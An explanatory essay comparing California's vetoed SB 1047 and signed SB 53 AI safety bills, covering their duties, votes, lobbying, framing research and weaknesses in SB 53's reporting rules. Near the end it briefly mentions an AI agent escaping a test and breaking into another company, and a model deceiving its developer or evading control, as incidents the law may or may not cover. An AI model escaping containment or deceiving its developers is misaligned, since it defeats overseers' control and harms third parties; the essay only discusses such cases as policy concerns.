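Two California bills written by state senator Scott Wiener make an unusually good comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess them and determine that they could not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024). Before training a model, developers would also have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reported. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis (2025) described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

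| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Scope | Models that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost over $100 million | The same computing threshold, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability and risk assessment | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
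| Outside checks | Independent audits and a state Board of Frontier Models | No compulsory audit; companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

Wiener may have found a better frame or asked for less, or Newsom may have been more willing to sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

The new bill, SB 53, sounded different from SB 1047. "Transparency" replaced "safe and secure" in the title, and Wiener wrote that the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success". When Newsom signed it, his office said it "builds public trust", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But SB 1047 already had "innovation" in its title, and both bills aimed to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one of the dangers. In Benford and Snow's terms, the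 diagnosis hardly changed, but the new bill proposed a smaller remedy, which "transparency" accurately describes.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain why he later signed SB 53. The Hill quotes his warning that SB 1047 could create "a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same focus, as three trade associations pointed out in a joint letter, repeating an argument they had made against SB 1047. So either this objection wasn't decisive, or Newsom could accept the flaw once the duties were lighter.

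The best evidence on whether the new frame was enough comes from the summer of 2025. Wiener had already proposed the transparency bill in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. To address opponents' concerns, legislators then kept the frame but weakened the bill. They dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed the July version, but the negotiators evidently didn't want to rely on the transparency frame alone.

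The votes suggest that SB 53 was only slightly easier to pass than SB 1047. The Assembly approved SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. SB 53 won 59 votes in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and its final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, before Wiener added the transparency duties. The bills had different outcomes mainly because of the decision of one person, the governor, and a randomised test could not have studied that decision.

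The new frame did not win over many opponents either. The same three associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. These positions may have been slightly out of date, because the committee listed them only days after the last amendments appeared.

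Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. They worked with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024 (the three groups' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024) and with the Secure AI Project in 2025. SB 53's supporters also included unions, children's groups and Anthropic. In its letter, Anthropic praised disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. The company preferred different duties, though it also liked the phrase "trust but verify", which came from Newsom's working group.

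The working group is the main alternative to the bill's smaller demands as an explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53. He set up the group after the veto, and Wiener built SB 53 around its June 2025 report. A governor can sign a bill that follows his own experts' advice without seeming to change his mind. But the final bill departed from that advice in places. Legislators removed the audits, although the group had stressed independent evaluation, and the bill used a threshold based on company size, which the group had cautioned against.

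The smaller demand and the working group together explain most of the record, leaving little that only the wording could explain. A bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's title would have tested the wording more fairly, but nobody introduced one.

SB 53 is still a binding rule, which is the last step of adoption. But it doesn't let the state block a model that fails a test, so it is weak evidence that California would accept the test rule under a friendlier name.

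### How rarely issues are reframed

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, examines 98 issues drawn at random from those that lobbyists in Washington were working on. Random selection kept famous successes from dominating the sample. *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the project, describes interviews with 315 lobbyists and officials. The researchers returned to one participant on each issue 18 to 24 months later and asked whether the arguments had changed.

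On 94 of the 98 issues, people were still arguing in the same general terms. Three issues had been partly reframed, with a new argument joining the old ones. For example, shopkeepers in the dispute over taxing internet sales began to argue that the government should treat all sellers alike. Only one issue had been completely reframed.

In that case, phone companies wanted Congress to abolish a tax on telephone bills, but the economy weakened, and legislators no longer wanted to give up $5 billion a year. The limited debate then centered on the government's need for money. The weaker economy had changed the frame, which hurt the side asking for a new policy.

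The researchers give several reasons why reframing is so rare. Opponents watch each other closely and answer any new argument. Lobby groups have spent years collecting evidence for their existing argument, and a group in a coalition has to persuade its partners before it can change the message. The trade associations in California also used an old argument in response to the new bill.

The researchers didn't count how often lobbyists had tried to reframe an issue, so the 4% doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Most of the issues were already well advanced, so the study can't show how an issue gets its first frame. AI safety may have been more open to new frames in 2023 than telephone taxes were. Two years is also a short time, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see what has changed since.

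Individual advocates may also have less influence over a frame than groups do. Junk and Rasmussen (2019), in *Framing by the Flock*, studied 50 issues in five European countries and found that a frame helped advocates when a whole camp of like-minded groups backed it, but not when only individual advocates used it. An experiment that shows one person one message can't detect this effect, so an advocate with a promising result should find out whether allies will use the message too.

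### Signs of hollow adoption

Adoption is hollow when officials or companies take up an advocate's language but accept little or no obligation. The signs are usually in the text of the law or the budget, and SB 53 shows that a real law can have some of them:

| What to check | Hollow version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Companies "recognise the importance" of safety | Companies must publish a framework and follow it, but they set its risk thresholds themselves |
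| Money | A new body with no budget | CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, depends on a later decision to fund it |
| Enforcement | Nobody can punish a breach | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Trigger | No incident so far would have counted | Loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or injury |

The duties are the hardest to judge. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Such a law changes little at first, but it can stop companies from quietly abandoning those practices later. SB 53 does this only in part. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

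Even if CalCompute is funded, it would begin with a consortium, set up by the bill, to design the cluster. The responsible state agency put the cost of that work at $2.5 million, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. An advocate who announces that California is building a public supercomputer for safety research is therefore making the claim at least one budget too early.

The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for these companies. Bad publicity may deter them more.

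The reporting trigger matters most for loss of control. If an AI agent escaped a test and broke into another company without hurting anyone, as in the Hugging Face breach, its developer might not have to report it. The law would cover the incident if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute at length whether it had.

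From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing went wrong or that the definition of an incident was too narrow to cover what did go wrong. The attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports, due on the same schedule, may help readers tell which.
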